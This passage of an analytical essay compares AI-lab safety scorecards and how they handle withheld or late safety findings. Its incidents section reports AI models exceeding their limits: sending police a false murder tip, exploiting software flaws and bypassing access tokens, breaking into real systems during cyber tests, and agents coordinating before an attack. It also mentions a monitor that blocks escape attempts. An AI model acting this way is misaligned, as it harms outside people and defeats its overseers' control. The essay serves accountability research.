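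Google DeepMind publishes more safety research than most other labs, but its output may not be large for its size. Stein-Perlman wrote that Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish some good work but "surprisingly little given how many safety researchers they employ".

### Scope, measurement and weight

Agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance records also often disagree about the same firm. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six of these agencies. They sorted the agencies' indicators into a common list of categories, then calculated how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources. Differences in measurement, where agencies assess the same thing but reach different results, often because they use different indicators, accounted for 56%. Differences in scope, where one agency counts something another leaves out, accounted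 for 38%. Differences in weight, where agencies disagree about how much something matters, accounted for 6%.

The same calculation isn't possible for the AI scorecards, because they have only five labs in common and FLI's reviewers don't publish their weights. The categories still help explain particular differences.

What each scorecard covers explains why Google DeepMind's research helps it in AI Lab Watch but not in SaferAI's ratings. It is also a major reason xAI ranks above Meta in the July 2025 Index. FLI's panel gave xAI a C- and Meta a D- for governance, a category that AI Lab Watch's 2025 version doesn't have. The panel also gave xAI a C+ and Meta a D for Information Sharing, which covers subjects such as voluntary schemes and lobbying. Meta's better grade for Risk Assessment, a D to xAI's F, did not make up the difference.

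Safety frameworks are the clearest case for measurement, because FLI's panel and SaferAI judge them under the same four headings. In December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+. SaferAI's paper from that month puts Google DeepMind 14 points behind Anthropic. This difference could come from different readings of the same documents or from different weights. In July 2026, reviewers praised Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. SaferAI also scores the company well for this, but its criteria for such security thresholds make up only 1.7% of the total score.

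The category weights in AI Lab Watch determine whether Meta or xAI ranks higher. Meta scores 28% for boosting safety research and zero for sharing risk information, and xAI scores the reverse. Their scores in the other five categories are identical. Meta ranks higher only because Stein-Perlman gives research 14% of the weight and risk information 8%. Swapping those two weights would put xAI ahead. Someone who cares mainly about whether labs disclose what they know about their own models could reasonably prefer xAI's record to Meta's.

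If differences in scope are an important cause of the disagreement, the scorecards should agree more on a subject they all cover. Openness about risks is close to such a subject. The next table compares AI Lab Watch's score for risk information, SaferAI's five disclosure criteria other than risk models, and the Index's grade for Information Sharing. SaferAI's figures are from the March 2026 version of its paper, and the others are from July 2025.

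| Lab | AI Lab Watch: risk information | SaferAI: disclosure promises | Index: Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 74% | A- |
| OpenAI | 32% | 59% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 29% | B |
| xAI | 28% | 29% | C+ |
| Meta | 0% | 27% | D |

On openness about risk, the scorecards contradict each other on only one pair of labs, Google DeepMind and xAI, compared with three pairs in the overall rankings. They all put Anthropic first and Meta last, though SaferAI scores Meta only two points below the next lab. OpenAI is second, tied with Google DeepMind in the Index. Someone who wants to know which labs are open about risk can therefore rely on the scorecards somewhat more than the overall rankings suggest. The overall rankings can also mislead, since Meta is third in SaferAI's total but last on openness in every scorecard.

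The scorecards still don't measure exactly the same thing, because SaferAI grades promises and FLI's domain covers more than disclosing information about models. These differences can greatly affect how labs compare. For example, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind less than half of OpenAI's score for sharing risk information, while FLI's panel gave the two labs the same grade.

### Borrowed evidence

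FLI borrows from both of the other projects, so its agreement with them is less convincing than if the graders had worked separately. With equal weights, the Safety Frameworks domain makes up 16.7% of the Index and the publication count makes up 4.2%, so about a fifth of the Index draws partly on material from SaferAI and Stein-Perlman.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) borrowed SaferAI's scores as well as its criteria. FLI's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the criteria with their weights and a percentage for each lab: 48% for Anthropic, 38% for OpenAI, 23% for xAI, 16% for Google DeepMind and 15% for Meta. FLI's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) has the same layout. FLI says that it leaves all scoring to its reviewers, but reviewers who see SaferAI's percentages may find it hard to judge the labs independently.

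The grades from that round fit this concern. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+. SaferAI's totals fall into the same two groups, with 33–35% for the first and 18–22% for the second. In Existential Safety, the domain that includes the publication count, Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. AI Lab Watch ranks these three in the same order in its category for boosting safety research.

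The resemblance doesn't prove that reviewers copied, since good evidence should lead different people to similar conclusions. By December, the panel's assessment of Google DeepMind's framework had also diverged from SaferAI's. The Index's ranking stays the same without the borrowed material. When both domains are left out, the July 2025 letter grades for the other four average about 3.1 for Anthropic, 2.4 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.3 for xAI and 1.0 for Meta.

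The graders could also agree simply because they had all missed the same unpublished result.

Because the scorecards share evidence, combining them calls for caution. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) averages the three into a single safety score, giving Anthropic 51%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 27%, and Meta and xAI 17% each. Averaging usually reduces error, but it does less here because a mistake in SaferAI's reading of a framework can enter the average twice.

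The scales don't match either. If an A, worth four points, counts as 100%, the Index's July 2025 scores range from 27% for Meta to 66% for Anthropic. SaferAI's scores for the same labs range only from 18% to 35%, so the Index has more influence on the ranking when the two are averaged. A plain average of the July 2025 scores is within two points of Arb Research's figures for four of the labs, but for Anthropic the average is 51% and Arb Research's figure is 43%. Arb Research may have used a different edition or conversion for Anthropic, or made a mistake.

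### Whether graders agree with one another

None of the three projects publishes a measure of how closely graders agree when they score the same lab on the same item. AI Lab Watch has only one grader, and FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

To measure how often scorers agree, they have to score the same text before they see each other's answers. SaferAI's process doesn't produce this data, because its researchers check existing scores. Stelling and colleagues write that they repeated the process until disagreements were minimal. This should remove careless errors, but reviewers who start from an existing score may not notice that they would have chosen a different one.

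Discrepancies in SaferAI's paper give a rough idea of how much individual scores can vary. For naming who is responsible for each risk, xAI has 25% in the text and 75% in the full score table. For internal audit, Microsoft has 50% in the text and 75% in the table. G42's internal audit score appears as 10%, 25% and 50% in different places. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which may be left over from earlier rounds of scoring.

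The overall scores, however, never differ by more than one point between the full table and the main text. With 65 criteria, a mistake on one has little effect on the total, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. SaferAI's totals are therefore likely to be more reliable than its scores on single criteria, but readers interested in openness have to rely on a few of those single scores.

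The Index has the opposite problem, because it has few grades and each one counts for a lot. Google DeepMind's grade for Information Sharing went from a B in July 2025 to a C in December and a B- in July 2026. It fell in December even though FLI praised the company then for increasing its transparency by completing the survey. The evidence and the indicators had both changed, and one indicator concerned a public statement from October 2025. But the panel's judgement may have shifted as well. Two of the eight experts on the December panel, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had left by July 2026, and one new member had joined. If the two who left were unusually strict or lenient, grades would have changed without any lab doing anything differently.

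*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offers a method that would help graders assess these frameworks. It has seven criteria, with 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Graders score a framework on each criterion from A (the "gold standard") to F (substandard). The paper proposes applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies or audits.

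In a survey, many experts grade the same framework separately, so the spread of their answers shows how much they disagree. A Delphi study adds rounds in which participants see a summary of the group's grades and reasons, usually without names, and can revise their own grades. Comparing the rounds shows which disagreements came from something a grader had overlooked and which remained after everyone had seen the arguments. An audit relies on fewer people but can give them access to internal documents, which a survey of outsiders can't replace.

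Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as robustness don't specify which practices would satisfy them. This is fair, and vague criteria also make it easier for graders to disagree. Stelling and colleagues provide checklists for their own criteria, but the checklists alone don't show that a second team would reach the same results. A better design would combine SaferAI's checklists with several graders working separately, as in the rubric's surveys.

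Checking whether graders agree wouldn't have to be expensive. FLI could publish how many reviewers graded each domain and how widely their grades varied, without revealing who gave which grade. SaferAI could ask an outside team to score a random sample of 100 of its 780 combinations of lab and criterion without seeing the original scores. If the two teams gave the same score on 70 of them, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 60% and 80%, which is precise enough to show whether a gap of one or two points between labs reflects a real difference. Stein-Perlman's checklist would need a second assessor for the same test.

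Graders could report openness separately, with one score for what a lab has promised to disclose and another for what it has disclosed. They now fold xAI's promises and Google DeepMind's papers into totals that mostly measure other things. GovAI's rubric would not fix this, because it covers only safety frameworks. Even if a hundred surveyed experts all agreed on the quality of a lab's framework, their grades would not show whether the lab had published its latest test results.

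## Known cases of withheld or late safety findings, and whether the grades caught them

Journalists, outside testers and the labs themselves have revealed several cases of withholding, which makes it possible to check whether the scorecards registered them.

Anyone who looks for a model's system card can see if the lab released the model without one. But when a lab finishes a study and never publishes it, outsiders have nothing to look for, and they usually learn of it only from staff, a journalist, an external evaluator or the lab itself. The table sorts seven cases by whether outsiders could see that something was missing.

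| What is missing | Case | Who revealed it | Delay | Effect on the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document | Gemini 2.5 Pro system card, 2025 | Outside readers and reporters | 22 days; 94 for the fuller version | None clear |
| A document | Grok 4 system card, 2025 | Outside users and reporters | At least a week | FLI criticised the testing, but xAI's grade rose |
| A result | Google DeepMind research papers | Current and former staff | Six months for some papers | None clear |
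| A result | OpenAI economic research | Four unnamed people | Unknown | None clear |
| A result | Claude Mythos 5's actions in UK government tests | The external evaluator | Unknown | Too recent |
| A result | Break-in by a Claude model, January 2026 | Anthropic | Over seven months | Too recent |
| A result | False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic | 83 days | Too recent |

The last column covers only the Index because the other two scorecards could reflect little of this conduct. SaferAI scores only safety frameworks, so a late document or an unpublished study can't change its ratings unless the lab also rewrites its framework. AI Lab Watch's last update was in September 2025.

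### Missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had not published any. Critics said the omission seemed to break promises Google had made to the White House and in an international code of conduct.

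Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a report on dangerous-capability evaluations "soon" and a full technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page card "meager". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. The longer report came out in late June, according to Fortune (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the current version to 27 June, 94 days after the model's release. Fortune also reported that British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust in August. Google told TIME that it had given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the model only after releasing it, so government testers could not raise problems beforehand.

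In the next Index, published that July, the panel gave Google DeepMind a B for Information Sharing. OpenAI got the same grade, but it had also been late that year, publishing the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch, so the equal grades don't show whether reviewers took the delays into account. Google DeepMind's late card may also have contributed to its low score for risk information in AI Lab Watch, but that can't be confirmed from the percentage alone.

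The Index is poorly suited to catching delays. None of its 37 indicators specifically measures how promptly a lab publishes, and FLI collects evidence up to a cut-off date. The cut-offs for the last two editions were 207 days apart. If a lab released a model on a random day in that period, a system card published 22 days later would still be missing at the cut-off about 11% of the time, and one published 94 days later about 45% of the time. A grader who checked only whether the card existed would therefore miss most three-week delays. Reviewers may still learn of a delay from the news reports they see, but they have no set way to count it.

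xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed this out almost immediately. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI had still not published one by 17 July. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that Google and OpenAI had at least tested their models and documented the findings, while xAI had not. According to Futurism, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company ran no dangerous-capability evaluations. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had results it could have published.

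The July 2025 Index, published the same day as Nolan's article, gave xAI an F for Risk Assessment. In December the grade rose to a D. The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had since shared more about how it assesses risk, but advised the company to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. The episode left no visible lasting penalty in the Index. The panel seems to lower a lab's grade while evidence is missing and raise it once the evidence arrives. That gives labs a reason to publish eventually, but a weaker one to publish on time, when customers and officials are deciding whether to use the model.

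FLI did notice another kind of gap in December 2025, when it listed the lack of a human uplift trial in Anthropic's latest risk assessment as a deterioration. Reviewers can spot an omission like this much more easily when the lab has published such a trial before.

### Studies that stayed inside the lab

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The article, which Ars Technica carried as *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), drew on conversations with seven current and former researchers. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or cast Gemini "in a negative light" compared with other models. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often needed to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing,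 according to extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

Competition explains much of this policy, and the report does not establish how many of the delayed papers were about safety. But a paper that compares Gemini unfavourably with its rivals could well contain a risk finding, and Google would then have commercial reasons to withhold it despite the safety reasons to publish it.

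An embargo could lower FLI's publication count, but only when it begins. If a lab finished 12 papers a year at a steady pace and started holding each one for six months, it would publish six in the first year and 12 in every later year, although every paper would still be six months late. Google DeepMind's count fell from 11 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, a change too small to attribute to any policy. Its grade for Existential Safety, the domain that includes the count, rose from a D- in July 2025 to a D in December.

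In December 2025, Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four people who said OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, moved to METR, the nonprofit evaluator, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI answered that it had only widened the team's scope. In a memo after Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

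The New York Times made more specific allegations in May 2026. According to Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, its unnamed sources said that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, had stopped or sidelined several projects, including one on AI's environmental impact and another on how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions. But in August, OpenAI published an unflattering study. Fortune (2026) reported that it found no correlation between companies' AI use and their revenue per employee, and that business use of OpenAI's products had stopped growing in late 2025. OpenAI therefore publishes some unflattering economic findings, though it may have left others unpublished.

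The scorecards were unlikely to catch this case. Economic research falls outside FLI's publication count, which covers technical work to prevent large-scale harm, and Wired's article came out a month after FLI had stopped collecting evidence for the December edition. OpenAI's grade for Information Sharing fell from a B to a B- in July 2026, but FLI's summary of its findings on the company doesn't mention the economics team. The panel's complaints about lobbying are at least as likely to explain the lower grade.

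Both cases became public because staff talked to reporters, so anything that discourages staff from speaking also hides evidence from graders. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, accused it of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers also warned that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) includes OpenAI's response to that claim. Even if OpenAI's stated reason is true, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

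### Incidents that came out later

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model filled in a form as someone who might know about the case. The police found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

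For 72 of the 83 days between the tip and the report, Anthropic didn't know what its model had done. It then withheld the finding for 11 days, taking nine to inform the police and two more to inform the public. Most of the delay was therefore a failure of monitoring. A lab that discloses everything it knows can still leave the public uninformed if it doesn't check its own records closely enough.

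The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a fee or an access token to reach data. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and left out some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It told the White House about the cases that involved government agencies, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

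In a more serious case that took longer to emerge, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had missed some transcripts. Its staff found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January.

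Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found no further cases as severe. METR's planned review had thus helped uncover a finding before METR had read anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment and alerts a person. If it works, it could shorten such delays.

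Outside testers can also publish a finding themselves. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and tested it without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Because AISI could publish its own findings, the public learned of the problem 80 days before Anthropic's analysis came out. SaferAI has a criterion for this kind of independence but gives it very little weight.

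A first disclosure can also be incomplete. Five days after Hugging Face made a break-in public, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported newly revealed details of how OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before the attack.

The July 2026 Index is the newest edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page. All these incidents became public after its 3 June cut-off, so its grades do not reflect them.

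### A small and lopsided sample

Four of the seven cases came early enough to affect the Index, and none of them clearly lowered a grade. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often the Index misses withheld findings. Even if they were a random sample, zero out of four would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 53%.

The table includes only cases that eventually became public. Findings that stayed hidden would be harder for graders to detect, so a detection rate calculated from these cases would probably be too high.

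The sample also doesn't show which labs withhold most, because a lab that searches 481 million transcripts will find more to disclose than one that doesn't search. Anthropic's models account for three of the seven cases, and Anthropic itself revealed two of those. DeepSeek and Mistral account for none, but neither had reported any results in the five danger areas that FLI examined for the July 2026 edition.

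The cases are better evidence about how the grading methods work. The Grok 4 case alone shows that a lab's Index grade can rise soon after the lab releases a model without a system card.

### Whether candour costs a lab

Labs also publish unflattering findings without being forced to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic released METR's independent review with the report. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models.

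A lab can also be open about what it leaves out. In a later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic marked passages as redacted and gave access to them to its technical staff and some external reviewers, whom it asked to judge whether the redactions were appropriate. Other readers can't see the missing text, but they know it exists and that someone outside the writing team has examined the decision to remove it.

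SaferAI's ratings neither reward nor penalise a voluntary disclosure. AI Lab Watch's category for risk information could reward one, but the site is no longer updated, so recent reports can't earn credit. The Index can reward disclosure through its incident-reporting indicator. Since July 2026, its Current Harms domain has also included an indicator on major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, so the same disclosure could raise a lab's score in one domain and lower it in another.

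If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, raising a lab's grade by one full letter for incident reporting would add 0.017 points to its overall score, and lowering its grade by one letter for the incident itself would subtract 0.019. Disclosing the incident would therefore lower the lab's score by 0.002 points. But reviewers choose their own weights, and a good response to the incident could also earn credit under the new indicator.

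The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has sometimes praised a company's candour in the Index without raising its grade. In July 2026 it credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, but Alibaba still fell from a D+ to a D for Information Sharing and from a D to an F for Risk Assessment. FLI also praised OpenAI's regular reports on malicious uses, but these are easier to publish than an account of the company's own mistakes.

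The clearest penalty for candour came from FLI's survey question on the timing of external tests. OpenAI gave an unflattering answer, and FLI recommended in its summary that the company evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. FLI made no such recommendation to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which had left the question blank.

Anthropic's grades suggest that disclosing problems does not generally hurt a lab. It publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than most labs and has had the highest grade for Information Sharing in each of the last three editions. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a B to a C+ between December 2025 and July 2026, but OpenAI's fell by the same amount, so the drop is weak evidence that disclosure hurt Anthropic. FLI could remove the penalty for disclosure in its survey by treating a blank answer as no better than the least favourable one.

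## How labs, researchers and the press received the grades

The labs have said little publicly about their grades. When reporters asked, most labs described their own safety work or did not reply, and only Google DeepMind and Mistral objected to the graders' methods. No lab accepted its grade in the replies that TIME, Reuters, Euronews and Axios printed.

### What the labs said

When TIME sought comment on the first Index in December 2024, Meta (F), xAI (D-), OpenAI (D+), Google DeepMind (D+) and Anthropic (C) did not respond, and TIME could not reach Zhipu AI (D), now called Z.ai. Whether a lab responds doesn't seem to depend on its grade. Anthropic has ranked first in every edition but did not reply in time for TIME's story in July 2025 or for the Reuters story that December, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*.

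In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the SaferAI and FLI reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" or all the industry's benchmarks. This was a reasonable complaint about SaferAI, which had stopped counting system cards and research papers. It was a weaker complaint about FLI, because the company had not answered FLI's survey, where it could have described its efforts. The statement also gave no examples of work the graders had missed.

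By December 2025, Google DeepMind had answered the survey and no longer complained of omissions. In a statement to Euronews, it described its safety framework and promised that its safety work would keep pace with its models' abilities (Davies, 2025, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches' and no tech firm has AI superintelligence*). OpenAI told Euronews that it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research. FLI's panel largely agreed, and gave OpenAI a B for Information Sharing, the second-highest grade. The panel criticized OpenAI for unclear safety thresholds, lobbying and weak independent oversight. OpenAI's statement touched only on oversight, mentioning that independent experts test its models.

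xAI sent Reuters the words "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated reply. Yet it had answered FLI's survey for the same edition, so its press office is a poor guide to how it treated the graders.

In July 2026 Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models. It said businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need, and that open models act as a check on a few labs deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. The objection is partly fair, because a lab can't filter what people do with a model that runs on their own computers. But open weights don't explain why Mistral came last, since Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and both scored more than twice as high. Mistral could also publish test results and the safety framework it promised in Seoul without changing how it releases models.

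### Who answered the survey

Answering the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) survey takes more work than issuing a press statement, so a lab's response to it is better evidence of the lab's attitude. The table shows which labs answered in the last three editions, with each lab's Information Sharing grade in brackets. The July 2025 entries come from the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

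| Lab | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No (A-) | Yes (A-) | Yes (B+) |
| OpenAI | Yes (B) | Yes (B) | Yes (B-) |
| Google DeepMind | No (B) | Yes (C) | Yes (B-) |
| Meta | No (D) | No (D-) | Yes (D+) |
| xAI | Yes (C+) | Yes (C) | No (D) |
| Z.ai | Yes (D) | Yes (C-) | Yes (D) |
| DeepSeek | No (F) | No (C-) | No (D-) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | No (D+) | No (D) |
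| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No (D-) |
| **Answered** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 9** |

FLI's press release on the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, since OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had answered the survey in July. Tegmark told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that Meta was now the only American company that had not completed it. FLI advised Meta to do so, and Meta completed the survey for the next edition, when xAI stopped taking part.

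Tegmark told Axios that labs had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, and that the higher turnout "shows that they care". But labs may just want better grades, and the number answering did not grow in 2026, although FLI graded one more company. Tegmark also said the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, though no lab confirmed this in the article.

In each of the last two editions, the five labs that answered the questions took the top five places overall. In July 2025, the three that answered came second, fourth and sixth. The recent pattern doesn't prove that answering raises a grade, because a lab with better safety practices has more to report and less to fear from the questions. Information Sharing grades also didn't consistently rise when labs began answering. Anthropic's stayed at A-, Google DeepMind's fell from a B to a C, and Meta's rose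 from a D- to a D+. DeepSeek's rose from an F to a C- even though it didn't answer.

Answering adds little directly to a lab's grade. If reviewers weight all ten indicators in the domain equally and treat an answer as an A and no answer as an F, answering is worth about 0.07 points overall (4 ÷ 60). In December 2025 xAI led Meta by only 0.07 points, so Meta's failure to answer might be the whole reason it ranked lower. By July 2026 Meta was 0.67 points ahead of xAI, about ten times what the indicator could explain.

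A lab can gain more from its survey answers. Google DeepMind gave FLI details of its unpublished whistleblowing policy, and FLI listed this as an improvement in December 2025. The company's Governance and Accountability grade rose from a D to a C- in that edition. The main risk is that a frank answer draws criticism, as OpenAI's answer about the timing of its external tests did.

### Objections from researchers

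Some readers of Stein-Perlman's 2024 launch announcement criticized AI Lab Watch in detail. One, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, objected that labs lost points for releasing model weights even though it was not clear that such releases were harmful at the time. The critic added that Meta had held back some image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was evidently weighing harms against benefits. Another reader checked the criteria and called the penalty a bug, arguing that a lab with an excellent policy for assessing risks should be free to release weights when the benefits seem to outweigh the dangers.

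Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He suggested also giving credit to a lab that showed it was ready to introduce a safeguard once its models became dangerous enough, but he had not put much effort into this because he doubted it would change any lab's score. As the same discussion brought out, a lab might then earn points just by saying it will do something. The critic from the Center for AI Safety already thought the site gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which are easy to break. That objection applies more strongly to SaferAI, which scores only commitments.

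The same critic thought the checklist focused too much on AI systems escaping human control and too little on other dangers, such as biological weapons. The critic also thought it was too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on labs. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful but disputed some of its facts.

Another reader worried that people would mistake a lab's rank for a verdict on its safety, when even the top-ranked lab can pose an unacceptable risk. FLI's letter grades reduce this problem, because the panel grades against a fixed standard and has never given a lab an overall grade above C+. But letter grades can be misread in another way. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use, and that good marks for disclosure or governance don't show how well a model will resist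 an attack.

A single standard can also suit some countries better than others. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades in July 2025. It acknowledged that self-governance and information sharing, on which it was grading them, are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI.

Axios objected that the graders are also campaigners, noting that FLI has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel includes Revanur, who runs Encode, and David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable. FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

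According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Tegmark said the Index was meant "to give the public a clear picture of where these AI labs stand". But he also uses the results to argue for legislation, saying in July 2025 that they revealed that self-regulation wasn't working and that legally binding standards were the only solution. Low grades support that argument, so FLI has an interest in them.

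This doesn't make the grades wrong. FLI's staff don't assign them, and SaferAI also found every lab's risk management weak in July 2025. But averaging seven reviewers' views can't remove a bias they all share. Adding a few experts who are less worried about catastrophe would better show how much the grades depend on the reviewers' outlook.

Praise for the Index needs similar care. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called such projects an essential step in holding companies to their safety commitments, but he was on the first panel. His endorsement of SaferAI's ratings, which Chow reported in October 2024, carries more weight because he was not one of the graders. John McDermid, a safety researcher at York who had no part in the first Index, considered the low scores unsurprising (University of York, *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, 2024).

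### What the press reported

Most headlines were about poor grades, broken promises or the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence. IEEE Spectrum's headline in 2024 was "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety". A year later, Kulp's article in Fortune led with the failing grades for existential safety. In July 2026 an AFP story in Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), reported both Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to deal with "existential" threats. Axios emphasised the weakened commitments, as did public radio in WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

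FLI encouraged some of this. Its July 2025 press release (Hardin, 2025) was titled *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In December, Tegmark told several outlets that the United States regulates AI less than it regulates sandwiches, and Euronews put the comparison in its headline.

Reporters mentioned openness, usually in a sentence or two. Chow explained that xAI had scored zero in SaferAI's first ratings because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. Davies reported that Z.ai was the only company to let outside evaluators publish their findings uncensored. The American Bazaar included FLI's advice that labs share more about their internal assessments, and WKBW listed model cards among the basic measures some companies had adopted. Readers of the TIME, Reuters, Euronews, Fortune and Axios stories discussed here could learn where a lab ranked but not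 much about how open it was, and none of those stories gave the number of safety papers a lab had published.

Being open about risks could even make a lab look worse. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), which focused on military uses of AI, cited the thousands of software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos found as evidence of the danger, but did not mention that Anthropic had reported them itself.

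NBC News disclosed that the reporter on its December 2025 story held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which had received money from FLI. The disclosure appears in an unofficial copy of the story, NBC News Clone's *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, which also includes a statement that the center had no input in the reporting. The story included responses from OpenAI and Google but no criticism of the Index's method.

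### Use by officials, investors and buyers

There is little evidence that anyone has put the grades to practical use. A United Nations University blog post discussed the 2024 results, which shows some interest from an international body but does not show that any official acted on them.

eWEEK's article is the clearest attempt to make the Index useful to customers. It recommends the Index as a benchmark for how AI suppliers govern themselves, and advises purchasing and security teams to ask for current test results, independent tests where available, and explanations of important changes to safety commitments. If large customers insisted on this information, labs would have a commercial reason to disclose more. But eWEEK doesn't name any company that has chosen or rejected a supplier because of its grade, and neither its article nor the university's post indicates that a legislator, regulator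 or investor has relied on one.

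## Whether labs changed what they publish

Scorecard makers want to change labs as well as describe them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) states that its panel's grades and recommendations are meant to "incentivize safer AI practices". Labs now publish some things they kept private in 2024, but the scorecards are only one possible reason.

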